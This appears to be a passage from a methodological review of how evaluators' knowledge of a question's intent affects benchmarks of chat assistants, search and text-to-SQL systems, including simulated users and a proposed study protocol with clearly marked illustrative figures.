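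*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a symptom checker's measured accuracy also depends partly on who enters the case. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* notes that doctors are more likely than patients to fill in missing details correctly. If an assistant asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder and the script doesn't mention it, a doctor can supply the answer that fits the illness, but a member of the public acting as the patient has to guess at something a real patient would know.

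A small study in The Lancet offers a loose comparison with real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic discussed their own complaints with a chatbot before an appointment. In more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. The nearest figure from the Oxford study is the 66% to 73% from the conversations, because both measure what the chatbot suggested. The comparison doesn't suggest that real patients give chatbots much better information than actors do, but the illnesses, chatbot and scoring method all differed between the studies.

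Acting seems likely to explain a fairly small part of the gap, though none of these studies measured it. To measure it, researchers could, for example, recruit people who recently had gallstones and ask each to describe the first day of symptoms to an assistant. They would also give each person's story, as a script, to someone who had never had gallstones. If both groups did equally well, acting would be a minor concern.

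### Supplying the context that a question leaves out

Unlike the exam questions and medical cases, many questions people ask chat assistants have no right answer until we know who is asking. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models and had GPT-4o sort them by what they left unspecified. About 76% allowed many different detailed answers, 19% depended on opinion and 18% lacked essential information. A question could belong to more than one group.

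Evaluators usually see only the question and two replies, and pick the better reply. Malaviya and colleagues added the missing context in the form of follow-up questions with answers, as if the assistant had asked the user for details. They built it in several steps:

1. Three language models judged whether each question needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did.
2. The models wrote follow-up questions for these, each with a set of possible answers.
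3. The researchers kept only the follow-up questions that all three models considered important, which left about nine per question.
4. GPT-4o picked one answer to each follow-up question so that the answers fitted together.

Suppose evaluators have to choose between two replies to "Is coffee good for you?", an example question from Malaviya and colleagues. Reply A says in two sentences that moderate coffee drinking is fine for most adults and helps them stay alert. Reply B explains at length how caffeine can raise blood pressure and how to cut down. The replies and most of the details below are invented.

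| Follow-up question | One possible asker | Another possible asker |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have high blood pressure? | No | Yes |
| How much coffee do you drink? | One cup a day | Five cups a day |
| How much detail do you want? | A sentence or two | A full explanation |
| Better reply | A | B |

An evaluator who sees only the question has to imagine one of these people or choose on some other basis, such as which reply reads better. An evaluator who also sees either set of answers can choose easily.

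Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the usual one, neither the models nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it, and in the third, both did. The researchers tested three pairs of models that were close together in a public ranking. Three people judged each of 100 questions for every pair and setting, and five other language models judged all 1,881 questions.

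### What the added context changed

Malaviya and colleagues report that context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 points. Every increase was statistically significant for the model judges, but only one of the six was for people.

Agreement here is the share of evaluators who sided with the majority, which is high even by chance. Three people choosing at random between two replies would score 75%, or about 69% if they called a tie one time in ten. The human evaluators scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it. They therefore agreed about as much as expected by chance without context, and only slightly more with it. This may be partly because the models in each pair were closely matched, since one good reply is often not much better than another. Five model judges choosing at random would score about 69%. The actual model judges scored 64% to 73% without context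 and 75% to 81% with it, a much clearer improvement.

The human evaluators who had context may have agreed more partly because they also had a checklist. Before giving an overall preference, they had to check whether each reply satisfied every follow-up answer, while evaluators without context gave only the preference. People who fill in the same checklist tend to reach similar verdicts, so a fair comparison would have given the group without context a checklist too, perhaps about accuracy and completeness.

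Context also changed which model won. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, with each question decided by majority vote.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% / 11% | 39% / 53% / 8% |
| Evaluators only | 41% / 51% / 9% | 54% / 46% / 0% |
| Evaluators and both models | 53% / 33% / 14% | 68% / 32% / 0% |

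People reversed their preference between GPT-4o and Gemini only when the models had also seen the context and written new replies to suit it. They might have switched because GPT-4o followed the extra instructions better. Comparing the top two rows tests whether missing context had misled the evaluators, because the models answered without context in both. Between those rows, people's verdicts on this pair barely changed, and the winners of the other two pairs stayed the same.

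The human samples are small. The percentages in the top row correspond to 33 wins for GPT-4o and 40 for Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Model judges rated far more questions, and their verdicts did change when only the judges received the context, both for this pair and for Gemma-2-27B against Jamba-1.5-Large. They also almost stopped declaring ties, perhaps because they counted how many of the follow-up answers each reply satisfied.

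Evaluators also relied less on style when they had context. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons evaluators gave, and the share about surface features such as tone, length and formatting fell by 5 to 7 points with context. If that reflects better judgment, it should reduce the approval that confused evaluators give to polished but useless replies (*d* in the approval model). But the classification counted "context adherence" as a reason about content. Evaluators can hardly give that reason without context, so some of the shift away from style was bound to happen.

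### Agreement about the wrong asker

Language models made up the context that evaluators received, and nobody asked the people who wrote the questions for the missing details. If the person asking about coffee was healthy and wanted a short answer, but the invented context mentions high blood pressure, three careful evaluators will all choose the reply that this person would have rejected.

An example with made-up figures shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose that 70% of people who ask about coffee would prefer reply A and 30% would prefer reply B. Without context, each of three evaluators independently imagines an asker of the more common kind 70% of the time. The invented contexts, however, describe the two kinds of asker equally often.

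| What evaluators receive | Agreement between evaluators | Majority picks the asker's preferred reply | Reply A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 79% | 61% | 78% |
| The question and an invented context | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The question and the asker's own context | 100% | 100% | 70% |

With the invented context, the evaluators agree perfectly, but they pick the asker's preferred reply no more often than chance. Without that context, they do slightly better than chance because they know what people usually mean. Reply A's share of wins is also further from the true 70% when the context is included.

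If the invented contexts described the two kinds of asker in the right proportions, reply A would win 70% of the time, which is the correct rate. The evaluators would still often be wrong about a particular asker, but their errors would cancel out across the set. A ranking of models can be right even when the contexts don't match individual askers, as long as they reflect what askers in general want.

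Malaviya and colleagues didn't check this. They had 251 people examine the contexts for 154 questions. These people judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, meaning that a person could plausibly give any of the answers. But plausible answers are not necessarily equally common. Also, nine follow-up questions with three possible answers each allow 19,683 different contexts, so an invented context will rarely match a real asker in every detail.

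Invented users are enough for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to check whether a model can adapt its replies to a beginner or to someone with a small budget. Malaviya and colleagues also used invented contexts to study which users GPT-4o's ordinary replies suit best, and the results suggested Western users with middle or high incomes. They treat this finding as tentative because a language model did the rating, and its ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with people's.

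### Judging from somebody else's point of view

Even an accurate description of the asker may not be enough if evaluators can't put themselves in that person's place. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge how well it suits them. Of the 51 mostly technical people they surveyed, 82% had done this, and 86% had encountered a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

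Itzhak and colleagues tried to automate the practice for programming tasks. They described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models judge pairs of replies from each user's point of view. On tasks that didn't mention the user, which model's replies were judged better depended on the user the judges had in mind. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. GPT-OSS-20B tended to explain things like a tutor, while GPT-5.1 gave short solutions. Both models were also among the judges, but the results were similar without their votes.

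The researchers then rewrote the tasks as each imaginary user might have phrased them, adding personal requirements. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's share of wins rose from 3% to 77%. As in the coffee experiments, the models could now adapt their replies, so the change reflects the models' behavior as much as the judging.

To check the model judges, six graduate students compared replies on behalf of the beginner or the advanced developer. They were told to ignore whether the code was correct and decide which reply served that user better. They later called the work difficult and exhausting, and some had skimmed the longest replies and relied on rules of thumb. They also found it hard to tell whether a reply met a user's technical requests, such as a request for a particular kind of analysis, when they didn't share or fully understand the user's underlying preference.

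| Average agreement on the better reply | Original tasks | Tasks rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 94% | 40% |
| Between students and model judges | 89% | 50% |
| Between model judges | 91% | 100% |

The students judged from someone else's point of view in both columns, so that alone can't explain the sharp drop in agreement. The rewritten tasks were longer, contained more requirements and drew longer replies, any of which could have made judging harder. There were only eight rewritten tasks, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Still, it suggests that evaluators can follow a simple instruction such as "judge this as a beginner would" but may not be able to apply a detailed set of someone else's preferences.

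The perfect agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Itzhak and colleagues had selected comparisons on which the judges already largely agreed. Model judges may also share habits, such as preferring a reply that visibly addresses every item in a description, when a real beginner might not care about half of those items. In the Alexa study, human outsiders likewise agreed much more with each other than with the users whose conversations they rated.

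As with search queries, askers could supply the context themselves, here by answering Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions. Some evaluators could see the asker's answers, others invented answers, and others only the question. Researchers could then check whether the groups that agreed most among themselves also most often chose the reply the asker preferred.

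## Studies in which people bring their own questions, and the substitutes for them

After their MISP-SQL experiments, Yao and colleagues suggested that future evaluators think up their own questions, so that nobody has to guess what a question means. This would remove the main source of false feedback, but also most of the convenience of using existing questions.

### What researchers give up

When participants bring their own questions, researchers don't have the gold answers that come with existing questions, and they lose control over how hard the test is. A larger study can make up for the lost control if hard questions turn up often enough. If one question in 20 needs a complicated query, a researcher who wants 100 of those has to collect about 2,000 questions. But if the participants resemble the system's future users and ask mostly easy questions, an easy test is realistic. The mix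 of questions is a problem only if taking part in a study makes people ask easier questions than they would at work.

People's own questions aren't necessarily easy in every respect. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, built a collection called SCHOLAR partly from questions that people had typed into a database of academic papers. Only 2.6% of its queries contain another query inside them, compared with 39.8% in GeoQuery, an older collection about US geography. But SCHOLAR's queries combine 3.3 tables on average, compared with 1.2 for GeoQuery's. The databases also differ, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from people choosing their own questions.

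Comparing systems also becomes harder. A team can save its participants' questions and try them on later systems, but unless the same participants return to judge the answers, the questions become assigned ones again. Chouldechova and Mease, who paired search queries with the people who had issued them, point out that some query owners drop out of any long study. Researchers then have to let the set of queries shrink or find replacement owners.

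People who write their own questions may not want the answers. Someone who has to write ten questions about academic papers may invent the last few just to finish. They will know what the words mean, but may not have decided what would count as a good answer.

In return, researchers get questions they might not have thought of. Iyer and colleagues cite an experiment with a calendar database in which a method based on paraphrasing machine-made questions could not generate 48% of users' questions. WikiSQL's designers used a method of this kind.

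### Scoring an answer without a gold answer

The easiest way to score an answer is to ask the person who asked the question. Iyer and colleagues did this with their database of academic papers. They ran three stages, each with ten new computer science graduate students, who each asked the system at least ten questions of their own. The researchers retrained the system between stages.

A student who asks for papers from the 2016 ACL conference and gets a list of ACL papers from every year may not notice the mistake. The system therefore highlighted the names it had recognised and labelled each as an author, a venue or a year. Where possible, it also showed another question that led to the same query. Students then chose one of five replies.

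| Reply | Meaning | Counted as correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The student is satisfied with the result | Yes |
| Incomplete Result | The query is right but the database lacks some records | Yes |
| Wrong Types | The system misidentified a name | No |
| Wrong Result | The result is identifiably wrong | No |
| Can't Tell | The student is unsure | No |

The share counted as correct rose from 25% in the first stage to 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third. These are approval rates, which differ from true accuracy for two reasons. "Can't Tell" counted against the system even if the answer was right, and Iyer and colleagues don't report how often students chose it. Students also made mistakes, rejecting 6.1% of the correct queries and approving 6.3% of the incorrect ones in the last stage. Most of the mistaken rejections occurred when the database lacked records needed for a total and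 students chose "Wrong Result" instead of "Incomplete Result".

If *A* is the true accuracy, then

0.635 = A(1 − 0.061) + (1 − A)(0.063),

which gives A ≈ 0.653. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so students' approval was a good guide to the system's accuracy.

It was a poorer guide to individual answers. Of all the system's queries, 22.3% failed to run, and presumably students approved none of those. About 12.4% ran but returned a wrong result. Students wrongly approved 2.2% of all queries, which is roughly one in six of the wrong answers they saw. The stage had little more than 100 questions, so this could mean just two or three mistaken approvals, and the true rate is very uncertain.

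Such mistakes also make systems look more alike. If students made them at the same rates with two systems, the measured difference would be 1 − 0.061 − 0.063 = 0.876 times the real one. In the approval model described earlier, outsiders who misread one question in eight would have about the same effect. So even people who know exactly what they meant to ask can shrink the measured difference between systems, because they can't always tell whether an answer is right.

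The alternative is to write a gold answer afterwards. Iyer and colleagues hired a freelance SQL programmer to supply a correct query for each question that students hadn't approved. The programmer could run queries on the database to check them but hadn't asked the questions. This moves the risk of misreading someone else's question from the evaluator to the person who writes the gold answers, and a misreading would go straight into the system's training data.

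Another weakness of checking results instead of queries is that an asker can approve a result produced by the wrong reading of the question, and the same query could fail after the next database update. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) demonstrated this with 1,206 ambiguous questions. Each had two reference queries, one for each reading, and both returned the same result on the existing database. Swapping two values in one column made the results differ for 424 of the questions (35%). The swaps were artificial, so the 35% doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But because the results can diverge, a gold answer should include a query, ideally one that the asker has confirmed in plain words.

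### Votes on people's own prompts

Public voting sites collect judgments from the people who asked the questions on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and later became LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Because voters wrote the prompts themselves, researchers don't have to invent an asker to supply context, as they did for the question about coffee.

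But the voters are whoever visits the site. Some have a real question and others are trying to trick the models with riddles, so a ranking based on their votes may not suit a hospital or an accounts department. People also often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when a reply is wrong. Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and that askers approve every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones. The approval rates are then 97% and 94%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to three. Choosing between two replies is a little different from approving one, but a more convincing style could still easily outweigh a three-point difference. Having experts check a random sample of the replies would show how often voters prefer a wrong one.

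### How people search when the question is their own

People also behave differently with their own questions, so assigned questions can make a test unrealistic even when everyone understands them. In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes (2007) had about 400 US internet users search from home. Each did four assigned tasks, such as finding the branch of a grocery chain nearest to a given postcode. They also did one search for something they were "genuinely interested in", after writing down what they hoped to find.

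| Average per session | Own task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Further queries sharing a word with the first | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

The table covers 399 tasks that people brought themselves and 1,188 that they were assigned. People spent almost twice as long on their own tasks but typed fewer queries. They kept returning to the same page of results and opening more of the links.

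Russell and Grimes suspect that people were more interested in their own tasks. They also point out that an assigned task gives people more words to search with and a clear stopping point. One assigned task was to find a man's watch for under $200 as a gift, while a typical goal participants wrote for themselves was "find a leather jacket". Someone with such a loose goal may start searching before they know exactly what they want, and work it out by looking around.

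The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because people's own tasks were all general web searches, while the assigned ones in the table were searches for local information, products and images. Russell and Grimes left out a fourth kind, news searches, because people behaved so differently on them, which shows how much the kind of search can matter. The averages for the three remaining kinds ranged from 132 to 178 seconds, all well below 287, so the kind of search probably doesn't explain the whole difference in time. Only assigned general web searches could confirm this.

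If the difference is real, assigned tasks could favour the wrong features. A tool that helps people rephrase their queries would get more use in a test than in ordinary life, and a results page that is pleasant to browse would get less. Russell and Grimes recommend mixing assigned and self-chosen tasks when the aim is to understand a whole search session, but they still consider assigned tasks useful for testing particular features.

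Asking people to pick their own questions introduces a bias too. In the query-owner study, the queries people volunteered had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google's US queries. Chouldechova and Mease suggest that people often misspell a query and then immediately correct it, and that participants looking through their history chose the corrected version. The researchers had also asked participants to leave out anything highly personal or confidential. A search engine test using these queries would put little weight on handling typing errors and would include few questions about illness or debt.

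Researchers can reduce this bias by recording searches first and asking about them later. He and Yilmaz logged people's searches and browsing for five days, then had them label the records with the tasks they had been working on. A researcher could draw questions at random from such a log instead of letting participants choose, though people who know they are being recorded may still avoid certain searches.

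Searchers have to label the goals of their own searches. In *Task Behaviors During Web Search*, Russell, Tang and Kellar first labelled 700 search sessions themselves, then had 23 people label 252 days of their own searches. The searchers' labels were the most accurate. It was very hard for outside observers and automatic classifiers to identify the goal, or even where one task ended and the next began.

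### Giving everyone the same situation

Researchers who need to give everyone the same task can describe a situation instead of assigning a question. Borlund (2003), in *The IIR evaluation model*, calls this a simulated work task situation. It is a short cover story that gives the participant a reason to search. In one example, students read that they will soon graduate and look for a job in industry, and that they want to know what employers will expect. Each participant decides what to search for and judges the results by whether they would help in that situation.

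Everyone gets the same story, so researchers can compare results across people and systems. Participants also know what their questions mean because they form the questions themselves. Borlund had people search both for invented situations and for real needs of their own, and found no significant difference in how they treated the two. She concluded that simulated needs can replace real ones. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that none exists, however, and Russell and Grimes did find differences. But their assigned tasks mostly specified the answer to find, while Borlund's stories left that open, so the two results may not conflict.

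Borlund recommends using situations that participants can imagine themselves in, as they could with the one that worked best in her tests. An interesting topic could partly make up for a less familiar situation. She also recommends trying the situations out beforehand, varying their order between participants, and including some real needs as a baseline. In *A study of the use of simulated work task situations*, Borlund (2016) reviewed 67 publications and found that researchers using the method often hadn't tailored the situations to their participants. Without tailoring, a retired teacher might have to imagine looking for a first job in industry, and would then be not much better off than an evaluator with an assigned question.

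Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015), in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, used similar stories to find out how differently people word a search for the same information. They wrote short "backstories" for 180 topics from the TREC search evaluations. In one, the reader's city has adopted a zero-waste policy, and the reader wants to know which recycling projects have succeeded and what they counted as success. Crowd workers read a backstory and typed the first query they would try. After removing unreliable workers, the researchers had 7,969 queries from 98 people, about 44 for each topic.

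Eleven people responded to the recycling story with "successful recycling projects". Others typed "zero waste policy", "reducing waste to zero success stories" or simply "council website". The last could come from someone who misread the story or from someone who thought the council would list good projects. So people who read the same backstory don't necessarily share an intent, although it gives them far more information than a bare query would.

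Bailey and colleagues ran the queries through a search system and scored the results with TREC's existing relevance judgments. Scores varied about as much between people's queries on one system as between the systems that had entered the TREC evaluations. A test with a single wording per topic cannot measure the variation between people's queries.

In a statistical model of one standard score, average precision, the wording of the query accounted for 55% of the variation left after allowing for the topic and the system. The corresponding figure for the choice of system was 20%. The 55% is somewhat inflated because the model included almost 5,000 queries but only about 150 systems, and a factor with thousands of categories explains a good deal of variation by chance. Wording still matters more after a standard correction, calculated from the published figures, which gives about 43% for wording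 and 19% for systems.

Two other problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain. TREC's assessors had never judged many of the pages that the new queries found, and the researchers had to count those pages as irrelevant, which penalises queries with unusual wording. Some backstories also differed from the original topics. One about oestrogen treatment in Britain left out "postmenopausal", which was in the original topic, so people's queries didn't quite match the relevance judgments.

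A backstory would suit a database test, because researchers can prepare the gold answer in advance and still see how people phrase the question. For the invented deliveries table described earlier, the story might be that the participant manages the Alloa depot and has to report how much it sent out in March. The main risk is that participants copy the story's wording. Bailey and colleagues tried to prevent this, for example by replacing the subject of a question with a pronoun. Even so, six of the 44 people who read the recycling story typed "what recycling projects have been successful", which appears word for word in the story.

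### Simulated users that know the intent

Another substitute uses a simulated user in place of a person but keeps the intended meaning of each question. Early simulated users compared each of the system's suggestions with the gold query. Newer ones are language models that are given the intended meaning and answer the system's questions in ordinary English, so they can test systems that ask open questions.

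A language model that simulates the user and has access to the answer may give too much of it away. To address this, *BIRD-INTERACT* splits each reply into two steps. In the first, a model classifies the system's question as being about an ambiguity already noted in the benchmark, as another reasonable question about the query, or as improper, such as a request for the solution. In the second, a model writes a reply using only what that category allows. If asked whether the "March total" meant crates or deliveries, the simulated user would consult the note on that ambiguity, but it would refuse a request for the correct SQL.

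The designers tested this on 2,100 questions that experts had sorted in advance. Ordinary simulated users gave inappropriate replies to as many as 67.4% of the improper questions, depending on the underlying language model. With the two-step method, the failure rate fell as low as 2.7%. Another language model marked the replies, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but marking errors could not easily explain such a large difference.

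The designers also compared the simulated user with people, because refusing improper questions doesn't make it behave like a person. Human experts worked through 100 randomly chosen tasks with seven language models, and the designers checked whether the models that succeeded more often with the experts also did so with the simulated user.

| Simulated user | Correlation with human results |
|---|---|
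| GPT-4o, two-step | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, two-step | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ordinary | 0.54 |

The two-step versions look better, but each correlation comes from only seven points, one per model tested. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.84 and −0.26 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.61. These intervals are too wide to establish that the two-step method is closer to people, although the improvement with both language models makes it more plausible.

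A high correlation would also not show that the scores themselves are right. If every system succeeded 20 points more often with the simulated user than with people, the correlation could still be perfect. Simulated users can do much better than people, as Bean and colleagues found with medical cases and Chang and colleagues with exam questions.

The people in the BIRD-INTERACT comparison were experts working on benchmark tasks, so they are an unusual standard. A manager with her own question might give vaguer replies, change her mind or lose patience. BIRD-INTERACT represents patience as a limit on the number of questions. In its conversational setting, the system may ask as many questions as there are noted ambiguities, plus three by default. A fixed limit is fair to every system, but real people's patience varies and probably depends on how sensible the previous questions were.

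Simulated users of this kind are most useful for estimating how well a system could perform if its user always knew the intent and replied accurately. They can't show how often real users do this.

### When the method depends on truthful replies

Some newer methods for deciding what to ask rely heavily on accurate replies. AskWise, the system that Liang and colleagues built, asks about a choice only if it can change the answer. In their main example, a user wants the total revenue from three completed orders that come to $100 and, possibly, a pending order with no recorded amount. If that amount is $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so the system has to ask whether they count. If the amount is zero, the total is $100 either way, and asking would waste the user's time. Once every remaining possibility leads to the same answer, the system returns it as certain.

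That certainty depends on the replies. Suppose the asker wants only completed orders, but an evaluator who doesn't know this says pending orders count. The system permanently discards the correct reading and reports $150 with the same certainty as it would a right answer.

Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 sales questions with a simulated user who always told the truth, and it got every answer right. A simple system that asked about everything asked the user four questions each time, but 79% of them were irrelevant, which leaves about 0.84 that mattered. AskWise asked between 0.81 and 0.84 questions on average, so it spares users almost all of the irrelevant ones but still asks those where a false reply does harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with real users can show how reliable the replies would be.

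### A protocol for one study

One design combines people's own questions with assigned ones. Suppose a company tests a database assistant with 60 of the employees who would use it. Each employee contributes five questions. The employee who contributed a question puts it to the assistant, and so does another participant, who receives it as an assigned question. Both sets contain the same questions, so neither can be harder than the other.

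1. **Collect the questions.** Participants read a plain description of the database that doesn't mention column names. They write down questions that have come up in their recent work and add a private note on each, explaining what they want to know and why.
2. **Check comprehension.** Before each session, the participant writes what they take the question to mean, because people can miss an ambiguity without realising it. Two judges who don't know how the session went compare this with the author's note, and nobody corrects the participant.
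3. **Run the session.** Participants answer each of the assistant's questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". After "cannot tell", the assistant keeps its best guess. Own and assigned questions come in random order.
4. **Score the result.** A database expert writes the gold query from the question and the note, without seeing what the assistant produced. After the author's session, the expert describes the query to the author in plain words and corrects it if necessary.
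5. **Account for every question.** The researchers publish how many questions they removed and why, and how often people answered "cannot tell".

The people who wrote the questions also restate them in step 2. If their restatements often differ from their notes, either the notes are poor or their intent has changed, and it would be unfair to expect anyone else to match the notes more closely.

These results are invented to show how to read such a study. They group the 300 questions by how the other participant restated them.

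| Other participant's restatement | Questions | Right before interaction | Right with the author | Right with the other participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the author's note | 225 | 171 | 198 | 195 |
| Differs from the note | 60 | 33 | 46 | 30 |
| "Cannot tell" | 15 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| All | 300 | 210 | 255 | 231 |

Interaction raises accuracy from 70% to 85% with authors but only to 77% with other participants, so a study with assigned questions alone would miss more than half of the benefit. The gap between the two groups is 24 questions, 21 of which are among the 75 that the other participant couldn't restate correctly. This suggests that misreading is the main cause, but authors may also know more about the data behind those same questions. Giving the note to some of the other participants would help separate the two explanations.

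The table also shows why researchers should keep the questions that people couldn't interpret. Dropping the 15 "cannot tell" questions would raise accuracy with other participants from 77.0% to 78.9% without any improvement in the assistant.

Using each question twice also reduces the number of questions the study needs. If the author and the other participant get different outcomes on 16% of the questions, detecting an eight-point difference takes about 194 questions (80% power at the 5% level). With separate questions for the two groups, it would take about 376 per group. The researchers should still collect more than 194, because questions from the same person tend to resemble each other.

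At little extra cost, they could give the authors' notes to a simulated user and rerun the same 300 questions. Checking whether it succeeds and fails on the same questions as the authors would be a much closer comparison than a correlation across seven systems. If they need to compare the assistant with published systems, they can add a set of benchmark questions and report the score on those separately.

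Suppose that the 60 employees first submitted 330 questions, and the researchers removed 18 because the database couldn't answer them, seven because the employees who wrote them didn't want a colleague to see them, and five because they were duplicates. The 18 unanswerable questions are worth using in a separate test of whether the assistant admits that it has no answer. The employees who wrote the seven confidential questions can still put them to the assistant themselves, as long as the researchers report those results separately.
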